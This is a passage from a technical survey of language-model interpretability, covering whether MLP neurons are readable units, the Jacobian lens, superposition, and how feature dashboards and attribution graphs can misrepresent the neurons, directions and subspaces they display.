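An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both this contribution and the inputs that activate the neuron. They interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

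The lens estimates which words a vector in the residual stream makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual vector at the same token or a later one. Each matrix of derivatives shows how a small change to the first vector would affect the second. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read a vector h, the lens calculates

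softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

J_ℓ estimates what the later layers would do to the vector, and norm rescales the result. W_U, the model's output matrix, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a short description of the vector.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and at the final layer the first is read as "cat" and the second as "John". If later layers usually move the first coordinate's value into the second, the logit lens reads the vector (1, 0) as "cat", while the Jacobian lens correctly reads it as "John".

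The Jacobian lens also has limits. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions distort the average. Their improved version clusters the activations, computes a matrix for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters with poor readings. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the original lens as useful but limited, and as suited to generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

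Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this through its negative pole, by subtracting its fixed vector. The neuron contributes the same name each time, though someone looking only at its inputs could easily call it polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates did not include "John".

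The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it covers only concepts added together, so it excludes neurons that serve different purposes at different times. A reading from the lens is an average, so it can miss what the vector does in a particular context. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

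### Readable neurons can still work in groups

Shone and Dunlap also found that changing only a few neurons seldom stops a model from recalling a fact correctly. Most of the neurons behind a fact represent concepts related to it, so a person can still understand how the model recalls the fact, but a single neuron is rarely enough to explain it.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 6 points. Eight readable neurons contribute 1 point each, and the rest of the model subtracts 2. Zeroing any one of the eight still leaves a lead of 5, and a researcher must zero seven to change the answer. Each neuron's score of 1 is accurate, but the group's score of 8 is a much better guide to what the answer depends on.

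Facts can also depend on combinations of readable neurons. Suppose a model has 50 neurons for countries and 10 for attributes such as "capital" and "currency". A pair with one neuron of each kind can specify any of 500 facts, so the model needs only 60 neurons for them. No neuron has to store unrelated facts, but an explanation of "Paris" has to include at least the neurons for "France" and "capital". *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata also considers the importance of combinations an open question.

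If neurons in different layers write in roughly the same coordinates, researchers can add their contributions. For example, if three neurons contribute 2, 1 and 3 along the same residual direction, their total contribution is 6. Researchers can then identify both the neurons that produced this total and the direction they have in common.

Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features because researchers do not need to train another model or collect labelled examples to find them. Researchers can also compare the same neuron before and after a model receives further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* to find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced.

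In the same study, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The gap in detection may come partly from combining units and partly from the labels, so it does not prove that a mixed direction is a better unit. But it means a readable neuron won't always contain all the information a user needs.

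### Superposition in the residual stream

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position. She thinks well-trained models close to full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile.

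The residual stream needs more compression because it carries information between all the layers. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 12 MLPs with 3,072 neurons each write to a stream with only 768 coordinates. The 36,864 vectors they write cannot all be perpendicular to each other, even if each neuron has one clear function.

Linsefors also cites a count from VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components. VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons. If the count is complete, the MLPs don't need superposition to fit all their components. But the components could still be misaligned with individual neurons, like the plural and informal directions in the three-neuron example. The count therefore supports her view of superposition, but does not show that single neurons are the right units.

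When more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions, the connections between neurons can be misleading. Suppose three neurons write to a two-dimensional stream in directions 120 degrees apart, and each of three later neurons reads from one of these directions. If the first neuron writes 5, the later neuron that reads from its direction receives 5, but the other two each receive −2.5. Someone looking only at the weights would see three connections from the first neuron, although only one is useful.

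Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term "interference weights" for connections like the other two if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that even a perfect set of features would have interference weights, because the features interact through a narrow residual stream. They agree with Linsefors about the stream but still describe MLP neurons as polysemantic, since a neuron can contribute to several features depending on context.

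### Which claims conflict with subspace attribution?

Most of the new evidence weakens the case for learned dictionaries, but not the case for subspaces. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because they thought neurons were unreadable. If people can describe most MLP neurons accurately, and small groups of neurons can account for a behaviour, researchers may not need a dictionary for that layer. But a group of whole neurons is itself a subspace, and Chormai and colleagues' formula can score it without rotation.

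The case for neurons conflicts directly with subspace attribution when a method rotates an MLP layer away from its neurons and treats the new directions as the model's real units. If neurons are the basic units, as Cammarata argues, this rotation mixes units that were already clear. His finding about the dog neurons also challenges the idea that a combination of neurons must be a feature if it varies with a feature. Using rotated directions therefore requires evidence that later layers use them too.

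Some evidence favors learned directions over single neurons. In ResNet50 and VGG16, people found the directions easier to understand, and the directions influenced the output at least as much. Cammarata might attribute these results to the networks' older architectures, but that would need testing. For language models, a fair test would compare rotated subspaces with equally large groups of whole neurons, chosen from the same MLP layer by the same measure of relevance.

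Other reasons for using subspaces hold whether or not neurons are readable. Two neurons with clear meanings can still have scores of 6 and −5 that always cancel to 1, or can each produce an answer when the other is missing. The evidence also covers only MLP neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, another forum post, notes that attention heads can be polysemantic too. The directions for name order in GPT-2 and the circles for weekdays are in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

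## How dashboards and other interfaces display feature units

Researchers can rarely tell what a neuron, direction or subspace represents from its weights alone, so they run the model on a large body of text, record when the unit is active, and summarise the results on a page. Each step loses some information, and the usual format suits a single direction much better than a subspace.

### How a unit becomes a page

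The first step in building a dashboard is to choose a corpus. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for many open models, built its page for one direction in the language model Gemma-3-12B from 392,802 passages of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens of general text. For a direction in the chat version of the same model, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, taken from conversations. A page can only show how a unit responds to text in the corpus, and cutting documents into passages removes any influence that earlier text would have had on the response.

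A corpus can also contain text that the model was never trained to handle. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes dashboards for a small model trained only on simplified Python code. Ordinary Python files contain comments and variable names with words this model had never seen, and the strongest examples made no sense. Removing or replacing those words made the dashboards clearer, but the dashboards no longer show how the units respond to ordinary files.

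The tool then runs the model on the corpus, stores the unit's activations and picks a few examples to display. The Gemma-3-12B direction has an activation density of 8.206%. If that is a share of tokens, the direction was active about 8 million times, so a page with 20 examples would show one activation in 400,000. Most pages show the strongest activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also includes examples at several levels between the maximum and zero, so readers can see whether the meaning changes as the activation weakens.

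To save space, the tool usually cuts each example down to a few words around the active token, but those words may not be what activated the unit. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input. The eight preceding tokens accounted for the activations well only in the first three layers.

The next step is to calculate which words the unit makes more or less likely. The standard method multiplies the unit's output direction by each token's output weights and lists the highest and lowest results. This counts only the unit's direct effect on the output. If a unit adds 0.2 directly to the score for "Austin" and also activates a later unit that adds 3, the page will show only the 0.2. The list also covers only the next word, while a unit can affect words much later in the text. In the first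 layer of Llama, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on an earlier token more than half the time.

Finally, a person or a language model writes a label for the unit. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes using GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, and automatic labels are now common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels are usually based on the inputs that activate a unit, so they omit its effect on the output.

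The Gemma-3-12B page, for example, has labels from two language models, "categories and types" and a longer one about prominent countable nouns in formal prose. But the tokens that the direction promotes include the word for "and" in English, Tamil, Khmer, Thai, Japanese and Kannada. The direction may well be active on nouns in lists, where "and" often comes next, but neither label covers this.

Even correct labels lose detail. The image classifier GoogLeNet has several neurons for floppy ears, each responding to slightly different ear shapes, lengths and surroundings. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore pairs each neuron with a picture instead of a word, and calls the result a semantic dictionary.

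### Groups of neurons in image classifiers

Interfaces that show groups of neurons are older than most single-unit dashboards. *CNNVis*, the tool introduced in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), draws each cluster of neurons as a large rectangle filled with smaller pictures of what those neurons detect. It bundles the connections between clusters to keep the diagram readable.

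Olah and colleagues had a similar aim in 2018. A layer of GoogLeNet has tens of thousands of neurons, counting each channel at each position separately, which is far too many to show. They arranged the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate it with a few groups. Each group has a non-negative weight for each channel and a non-negative strength at each position.

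Suppose a layer has three channels, with activations (4, 2, 0) at one position and (0, 1, 3) at another. Two groups reproduce these activations exactly. The first has the channel pattern (2, 1, 0) and a strength of 2 at the first position, and the second has the pattern (0, 1, 3) and a strength of 1 at the second position. Channel 2 belongs to both groups. A neuron group, as Olah and colleagues use the term, is therefore a direction that mixes channels with different weights, not a set of whole neurons.

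They score a group the same way as any other direction. If the output's rates of change for the three channels are 1, −2 and 1, the second group scores 1. The first group scores 0, because its channels contribute 4 and −4. The interface would show the first group as strongly active but with no effect on the output, and would not show that two large effects had cancelled. Factorising the attribution scores instead of the activations would group channels by their effects, and the article suggests this for users who want to know what caused a prediction.

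These groups apply to only one image. Goodfire later used the same technique on SAE latents. Its *Painting with concepts* describes an image tool in which each concept is a weighted sum of latents.

Other tools find groups that hold across many images. NeuroCartography, by Park and colleagues, finds clusters of neurons that respond to the same concept and shows how the concepts are related. A polysemantic neuron is hard to place because it may belong in several clusters. *NeurFlow* (2025) first divides each neuron's example images into sets with a common meaning, then clusters the sets, so a neuron that responds to cats and cars can appear in one group for each.

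DRSA divides a layer into subspaces with separate evidence for a class. To let users inspect these subspaces, Chormai and colleagues propose showing one or a few typical examples for each. In their test on photographs of cartons, these examples were enough to identify the subspace for Chinese watermarks. They report that DRSA detected the watermarks better than SpRAy, an earlier method, and expect a larger advantage when a spurious cue's position varies between images.

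The user can then remove the cue by subtracting its subspace's score from the prediction. If four subspaces contribute 3, 1, 2 and 4 to an output of 10, and the last detects watermarks, the corrected output is 6. By conservation, this is also the sum of the other three scores. The correction changes only the final number, so the network still processes the watermark, and any effect the watermark has on the other subspaces remains.

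### One page for each direction

According to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Neuronpedia first collected volunteers' explanations of neurons, then switched to SAE latents. By November 2026, Neuronpedia users could search more than 50 million latents and other vectors, either by label text or by entering a passage to see which units it activates. Users can also type their own text on a unit's page and see the activations immediately.

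Neuronpedia has since returned to neurons. On November 9, 2026, it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Those explanations cover at most about 15% of the neurons. Goodfire also moved toward neurons. By February 2026, it had retired the SAE interface described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and in November it linked a neuron atlas to its study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

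SAE latents are usually zero or positive, but neurons in gated MLPs can also be strongly negative, so they need a different dashboard page. Tigges and colleagues found that these neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A page that shows only the examples with the highest activations would leave out those below the 3rd percentile. For the Python model, Lin and colleagues put the strongest positive and negative examples side by side and labelled them separately. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted".

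A direction that mixes neurons can also have two meaningful ends. *ICA Lens*, which Neuronpedia added in the same November release, finds directions whose activations are unusually selective and distinguishes the positive and negative ends of each.

### Finding the right page

When there are millions of pages, users need help deciding which to open. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer for people who want to know why a text classifier makes mistakes. The main example in their paper, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, is a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. Its SAE has 6,144 latents, at most eight of which can be active on any one token.

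SAEfarer lists the latents in a table and ranks them by a type of prediction or error. For instance, a user can ask for latents linked to science articles that the model misclassifies as business. For each latent, SAEfarer calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it have that error. A separate page shows a latent's examples, its errors, and how the model's predictions vary with its activation.

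Ranking by percentage can favour rare latents. A latent that is active on only two articles, both misclassified, scores 100% and ranks above one that is active on 500 articles, 300 of them misclassified. The table includes each latent's frequency, so a careful user can notice this. The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only correlation, so a latent for company names might be common in misclassified articles without causing any of the mistakes.

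Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs tried SAEfarer in a user study. After a tutorial and some practice, each student spent 30 minutes using it to explore the news classifier. They rated its usability between 70 and 90 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, with an average of 79, which counts as "good". The study didn't measure whether they reached correct conclusions about the classifier.

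The students complained that the short snippets sometimes did not show what a latent meant or whether the classifier was wrong, and they wanted to read whole articles. Copying a snippet into SAEfarer's test box could give different activations, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original activations. Several students also wanted to study groups of latents that are active together, but the tool shows each latent separately.

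*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that starts from a list of concepts instead of a list of latents. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The tool searches about 65,000 latents in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and keeps those whose labels are similar in meaning to a concept on the list. This reduces about 1.7 million latents to a manageable number, but a latent with a poor label will not appear, and a search for "fox" mostly finds latents for Fox News rather than the animal.

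The tool displays the selected latents in a UMAP plot and a ball mapper graph. UMAP is a common method for projecting high-dimensional points onto a flat map. It can separate points that were close together, as it did with two latents for music albums that were each other's nearest neighbors. To make the ball mapper graph, the tool covers the points with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a point. This graph placed both album latents in the same node. Yan and colleagues support the design with a few such examples, which show that UMAP can mislead but don't measure how often users draw better conclusions from the graph.

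### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows many units at once, with the connections that led to one prediction. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The nodes are input tokens, active features, possible output tokens and error nodes. A connection's strength is the first node's activation multiplied by the weight of the path to the second. The researchers hold attention patterns fixed, so the connections into a feature add up to its input.

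The error nodes represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a reader can see how much they contributed but not what caused it. One graph covers a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, which made it impossible to trace why the model refused. Showing these nodes is still better than leaving them out, because readers can see the gap in the explanation.

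Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers therefore remove nodes that have little influence on the output, which is a choice about how much to explain. These are the results for one graph of how a model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
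| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes the graph still shows, rather than from errors or removed nodes. A higher score is better, and the score is different from the circuit measure of the same name.

The fixed attention patterns leave another gap, which no node in the graph marks. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Other researchers have started to fill this gap since Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced public tools for making these graphs, with an interface hosted by Neuronpedia. Lin and colleagues describe graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that represent attention with triangular nodes and list, for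 each node, the features that caused attention from one position to another.

### Grouping nodes by hand

Users can merge nodes that play the same role into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. A single box labelled "Digital" is a fair summary of them because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive connections to the same later nodes.

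Which features belong in a supernode depends on the prompt. To explain why a model answers "basketball" after a sentence about Michael Jordan, the researchers included a feature in a supernode even though it responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. They included it because of what it does on this prompt, and the same grouping could be misleading in a graph of another prompt.

Researchers check a supernode by reversing the activations of all its features and seeing whether later nodes change as the graph predicts. On the sum 36 + 59, reversing the features for a final digit of 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The final digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as expected if separate groups of features handle them. But reversing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, which has no such clear explanation.

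Manual grouping is slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. The choices are also hard to reproduce, because the researchers group features sometimes by the text that activates them, sometimes by their effects on the output, and sometimes by their connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their output directions and by their connections, but no single method produced all the groups they needed.

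### Grouping nodes automatically

Later tools automate the work with narrower rules. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives each feature a role and a name, and merges features that share both. A feature that is consistently strongest on "Texas" is named "Texas", while one that is strongest just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". To test the groups, the method suppresses the features for one place and strengthens those for another. It then compares the result with the effect of changing other features that have the same total influence on the graph, because a successful swap might otherwise show only that the features were influential.

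*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) takes a simpler approach that works for both MLP neurons and transcoder features. The approach ignores each feature's layer, position, and connections to other features, so it may merge units that have similar meanings but act at different stages. The groups can still be useful for exploring. In one case, groups related to rivers were active on a prompt that did not mention water, and Gemma-2-2B then continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River".

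*ADAG* groups MLP neurons by what they do. For each neuron, Arora and colleagues record how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. They compare two neurons on both lists, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same pattern and −1 for opposite ones. They set negative similarities to zero and combine the two values x and y as

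2xy / (x + y)

An input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6 give a combined score of 0.72. If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects, with similarities of 0.9 and −0.8, the score is 0. An ordinary clustering method might group them anyway because their inputs match so well.

On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the neuron pairs within *ADAG*'s groups had opposite effects on every output token, compared with 14% to 20% for three standard clustering methods. *ADAG*'s groups were also much more equal in size, while the standard methods tended to put most neurons into one large group.

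The 0.1% figure leaves out partial disagreements, such as two neurons that both promote "Austin" but push "Dallas" in opposite directions. The groups are also not very distinct. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well separated they are, they scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The user chooses the number of groups, and changing it would change the boundaries, so a box in the finished graph is not necessarily a natural unit of the model.

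### Opposite contributions inside one node

*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators. A graph for one part of an image typically has about 10,000 nodes because the same feature appears at many positions. Merging these nodes by adding up each feature's contributions over all positions makes the graph about ten times smaller. This keeps the total contribution the same but, according to the paper, can hide contributions that cancel each other out.

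Suppose feature A contributes 4 at one position and −3 at another, while feature B contributes 2 at a single position. Merging the positions by adding their contributions gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, so B looks more important. If the effects are additive, removing A everywhere lowers the output by only 1. But removing A at just the first position lowers the output by 4, twice as much as removing B. The merged score correctly measures the effect of the whole feature, but it misleads someone who wants to know what happens at one place in the image.

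Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by preferring supernodes whose members affect later nodes in the same direction. An interface could also show the positive and negative parts separately, for example as "+4, −3, total 1". This would take up little space, and readers would know to open the group before relying on its total.

Sometimes the total is the better summary, as with the two neurons whose scores of 6 and −5 always cancelled. The tool would have to check other prompts to tell whether the contributions cancel consistently or only by coincidence.

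### What a multi-dimensional unit needs

The standard dashboard ranks examples by a single number, which works for a direction but not for a larger subspace. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, their positions are:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
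| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | 1 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | 1 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 1 |

The activation within the subspace has the same length for every day of the week, so if a dashboard ranked examples by length, the obvious choice, small random differences would in practice decide the order. The top examples would be a mixture of all seven days. A language model would probably label the unit "days of the week", which is true but leaves out how the subspace tells one day from another.

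Giving each coordinate its own page doesn't help much. The first page would list Monday at the top, then Tuesday and Sunday tied, and the second would list Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Thursday. If the pages showed only positive activations, Friday and Saturday would appear on neither. The labels would also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the axes would put other days at the top without changing the subspace.

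A third option is to split the unit into seven directions, one for each day, which is close to what an ordinary SAE often does. Each page would be clear, but no page would show that Monday is next to Tuesday or that the days form a circle.

A page for the whole subspace therefore needs a plot of the examples by position. The plot should show individual points instead of a smooth ring, since the days of the week behave like seven separate states. A point's angle shows which day the model represents. Its distance from the center gives some idea of how definite the day is, because that distance shrinks when a prompt leaves the day uncertain.

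The reader also needs a separate list of promoted words for each part of the plot. The positions of the seven days add up to zero, so if the effect on the output is proportional to position, the average effect over all days is also zero. A page that averaged over its examples would then show no promoted words, even if the subspace strongly promoted a different word for each day.

A subspace's attribution score can also hide opposite effects. If the subspace's activation is (4, 3) and the model's response is (1, −1), the score is 4 − 3 = 1. The separate values 4 and −3 depend on the choice of axes, so a display could instead draw the activation and the response as two arrows, with lengths of 5 and 1.41 and an angle of about 82 degrees between them. Rotating the axes doesn't change these lengths or the angle. A reader could then see that the subspace is active, and that the score is small because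 the activation is almost at right angles to the direction the model responds to.

A plot like this works for two dimensions, or perhaps three. The DRSA subspaces in VGG16 had 128 dimensions, and projecting them onto two brings back the distortions that Yan and colleagues found with UMAP. Their ball mapper could group the examples within a subspace instead, but it introduces other distortions. On the weekday circle, balls with a radius of 0.9 centered on Monday, Wednesday and Friday cover all seven days. The first two share Tuesday and the last two share Thursday, but nothing links Saturday to Sunday, so the graph is a chain instead of a circle. Small examples like this one, where the shape is known, would be a useful check before anyone relies on such a display for a larger subspace.

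For a narrow task, a tool can show a feature's activation on every input in a small set instead of ranking examples. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they ran the model on all the two-digit problems and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number along each side. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and regularly spaced dots mean it responds to particular final digits. The same approach would suit the weekday circle, with the starting day on one side, the number of days to add on the other, and color showing the position in the subspace.

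## Whether a dashboard shows its unit faithfully

A dashboard reduces thousands or millions of activations to a few examples, some statistics and a label. Every example on a page can be genuine and the page can still give the wrong idea of the unit. Researchers can check a page by answering five questions:

- Recall: of the inputs that activate the unit, how many fit the label?
- Precision: of the inputs that fit the label, how many activate the unit?
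- Transfer: does the label still hold on a different kind of text or image?
- Effect: does changing the unit change the output as the page suggests?
- Remainder: how much of the unit's behaviour does the page leave unexplained?

In this section, recall and precision measure how well the label predicts when the unit is active. Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector for the concept in the label, which swaps the two terms. They use "recall" or "sensitivity" for the share of matching inputs that activate the unit, which this section calls precision.

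### A page that looks perfect with 20% recall

Suppose researchers run a model on 100,000 passages and record when one unit is active:

| Passages | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About cats | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not about cats | 800 | 98,700 | 99,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 200 strongest activations are all on passages about cats, so the page shows 20 cat passages and the label "cats". The unit also activates, more weakly, on 800 passages about cars. The label therefore covers only 200 of the 1,000 active passages, a recall of 20%. The unit is inactive on 300 of the 500 cat passages, so the label's precision is 40%. Someone who used the label to guess whether the unit was active would still be right on 98.9% of passages, because most passages are not about cats and do not activate the unit.

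Researchers therefore usually score a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. A language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the unit. The label "cats" would score about 100% on the 50 passages that activate the unit most strongly and 50 random inactive ones. If the 50 active passages were instead chosen at random, only about 10 would be about cats, and the score would fall to about 60%.

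Even the better version gives little information about precision. Suppose a second unit is active on the same 200 cat passages and nothing else. The label "cats" now has 100% recall but still only 40% precision. Fifty random inactive passages will usually include none about cats, so the label scores nearly 100%. To detect the problem, researchers have to include inactive passages that fit the label.

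### Scores for written descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested precision and recall separately on GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions from the 0.6% that OpenAI's method had scored highest. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the description.

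The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, but it was inactive on "Thursday" in another sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Recall depends partly on the activation threshold, which the researchers set at zero. A description might cover a larger share of the strong activations.

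OpenAI's method scored each description on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including it. The description would almost always get a perfect score, although one of the two numbers it names is wrong. Among the 300 descriptions, OpenAI's score had almost no correlation (−0.1) with accuracy on the new test, possibly in part because all 300 had similarly high scores.

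Descriptions now do better on commonly used tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 random latents from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples. It then used the description to predict whether the latent was active on each of 100 passages, 50 that activated it to varying degrees and 50 random ones that did not. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for a BatchTopK SAE, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

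The 0.90 can't be compared with the older 0.64 and 0.50, because it combines active and inactive passages in one score. It is reasonable evidence of good recall, since the active passages covered a range of strengths. It is much weaker evidence of precision, for the same reason as in the second cat example. The detection test that Tigges and colleagues ran on neurons has the same limit.

### Latents that miss similar text

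Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured precision without a written label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9 had high sensitivity. But 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth and eight that were active on none. In three of these eight cases, the test may be at fault, because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the latent and so gave it no earlier context. The estimates are also rough because each latent was tested on only ten passages. A latent that responds to 20% of similar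 text would be active on none of the ten about 11% of the time.

In a blind test, human raters compared GPT-4.1-mini's new passages with each latent's real examples. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it. Poor writing therefore explains few of the failures. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

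These results cover only a minority of latents. Tian and colleagues shortened each example to about ten tokens on either side of the active token and excluded latents that failed to respond to more than a tenth of their own shortened examples. This removed 51% of the latents in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. Dashboard excerpts are often about this short, so latents can also fail to respond to them without the surrounding text.

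A latent can also switch off because of how an SAE selects its active latents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input. If k is 2 and paraphrasing the input changes three latents' scores from 5, 2.1 and 2.0 to 5, 2.0 and 2.1, the second latent switches off even though its score fell by only 0.1. In their experiments on GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it.

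The effect was largest for rare latents, defined here as those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the share of these latents that survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. An extra training term that kept latents ranked above their close competitors raised the share by 8.8 percentage points on new texts. Some of the remaining losses may be correct behaviour, because a paraphrase can remove the word that a latent detects.

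The two studies disagree about which SAE settings are safest. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and rose when more latents were active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference and that rare latents became less stable when more latents were active. The second study used much smaller dictionaries, a different kind of test text and mostly different types of SAE, so either pattern may be specific to its setting. A page should give the sensitivity of its own latent, since readers cannot infer it from dictionary size.

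### A different meaning on different text

The strongest examples also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language model BERT using sentences from four sources. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences mostly began with a date. In novels, they described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have confidently written a misleading label.

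Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that most activated a random direction, and 14% of those chosen at random. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The geometry of BERT's sentence vectors explains much of this. Suppose Quora questions about songs lie near the point (4, 3), Wikipedia sentences with dates lie near (4, −3), and no other sentences have a first coordinate that high. Ranking each dataset by the first coordinate puts songs at the top of the Quora list and dates at the top of the Wikipedia list. Each list looks consistent even if the first coordinate represents neither songs nor dates, because BERT places similar sentences close together.

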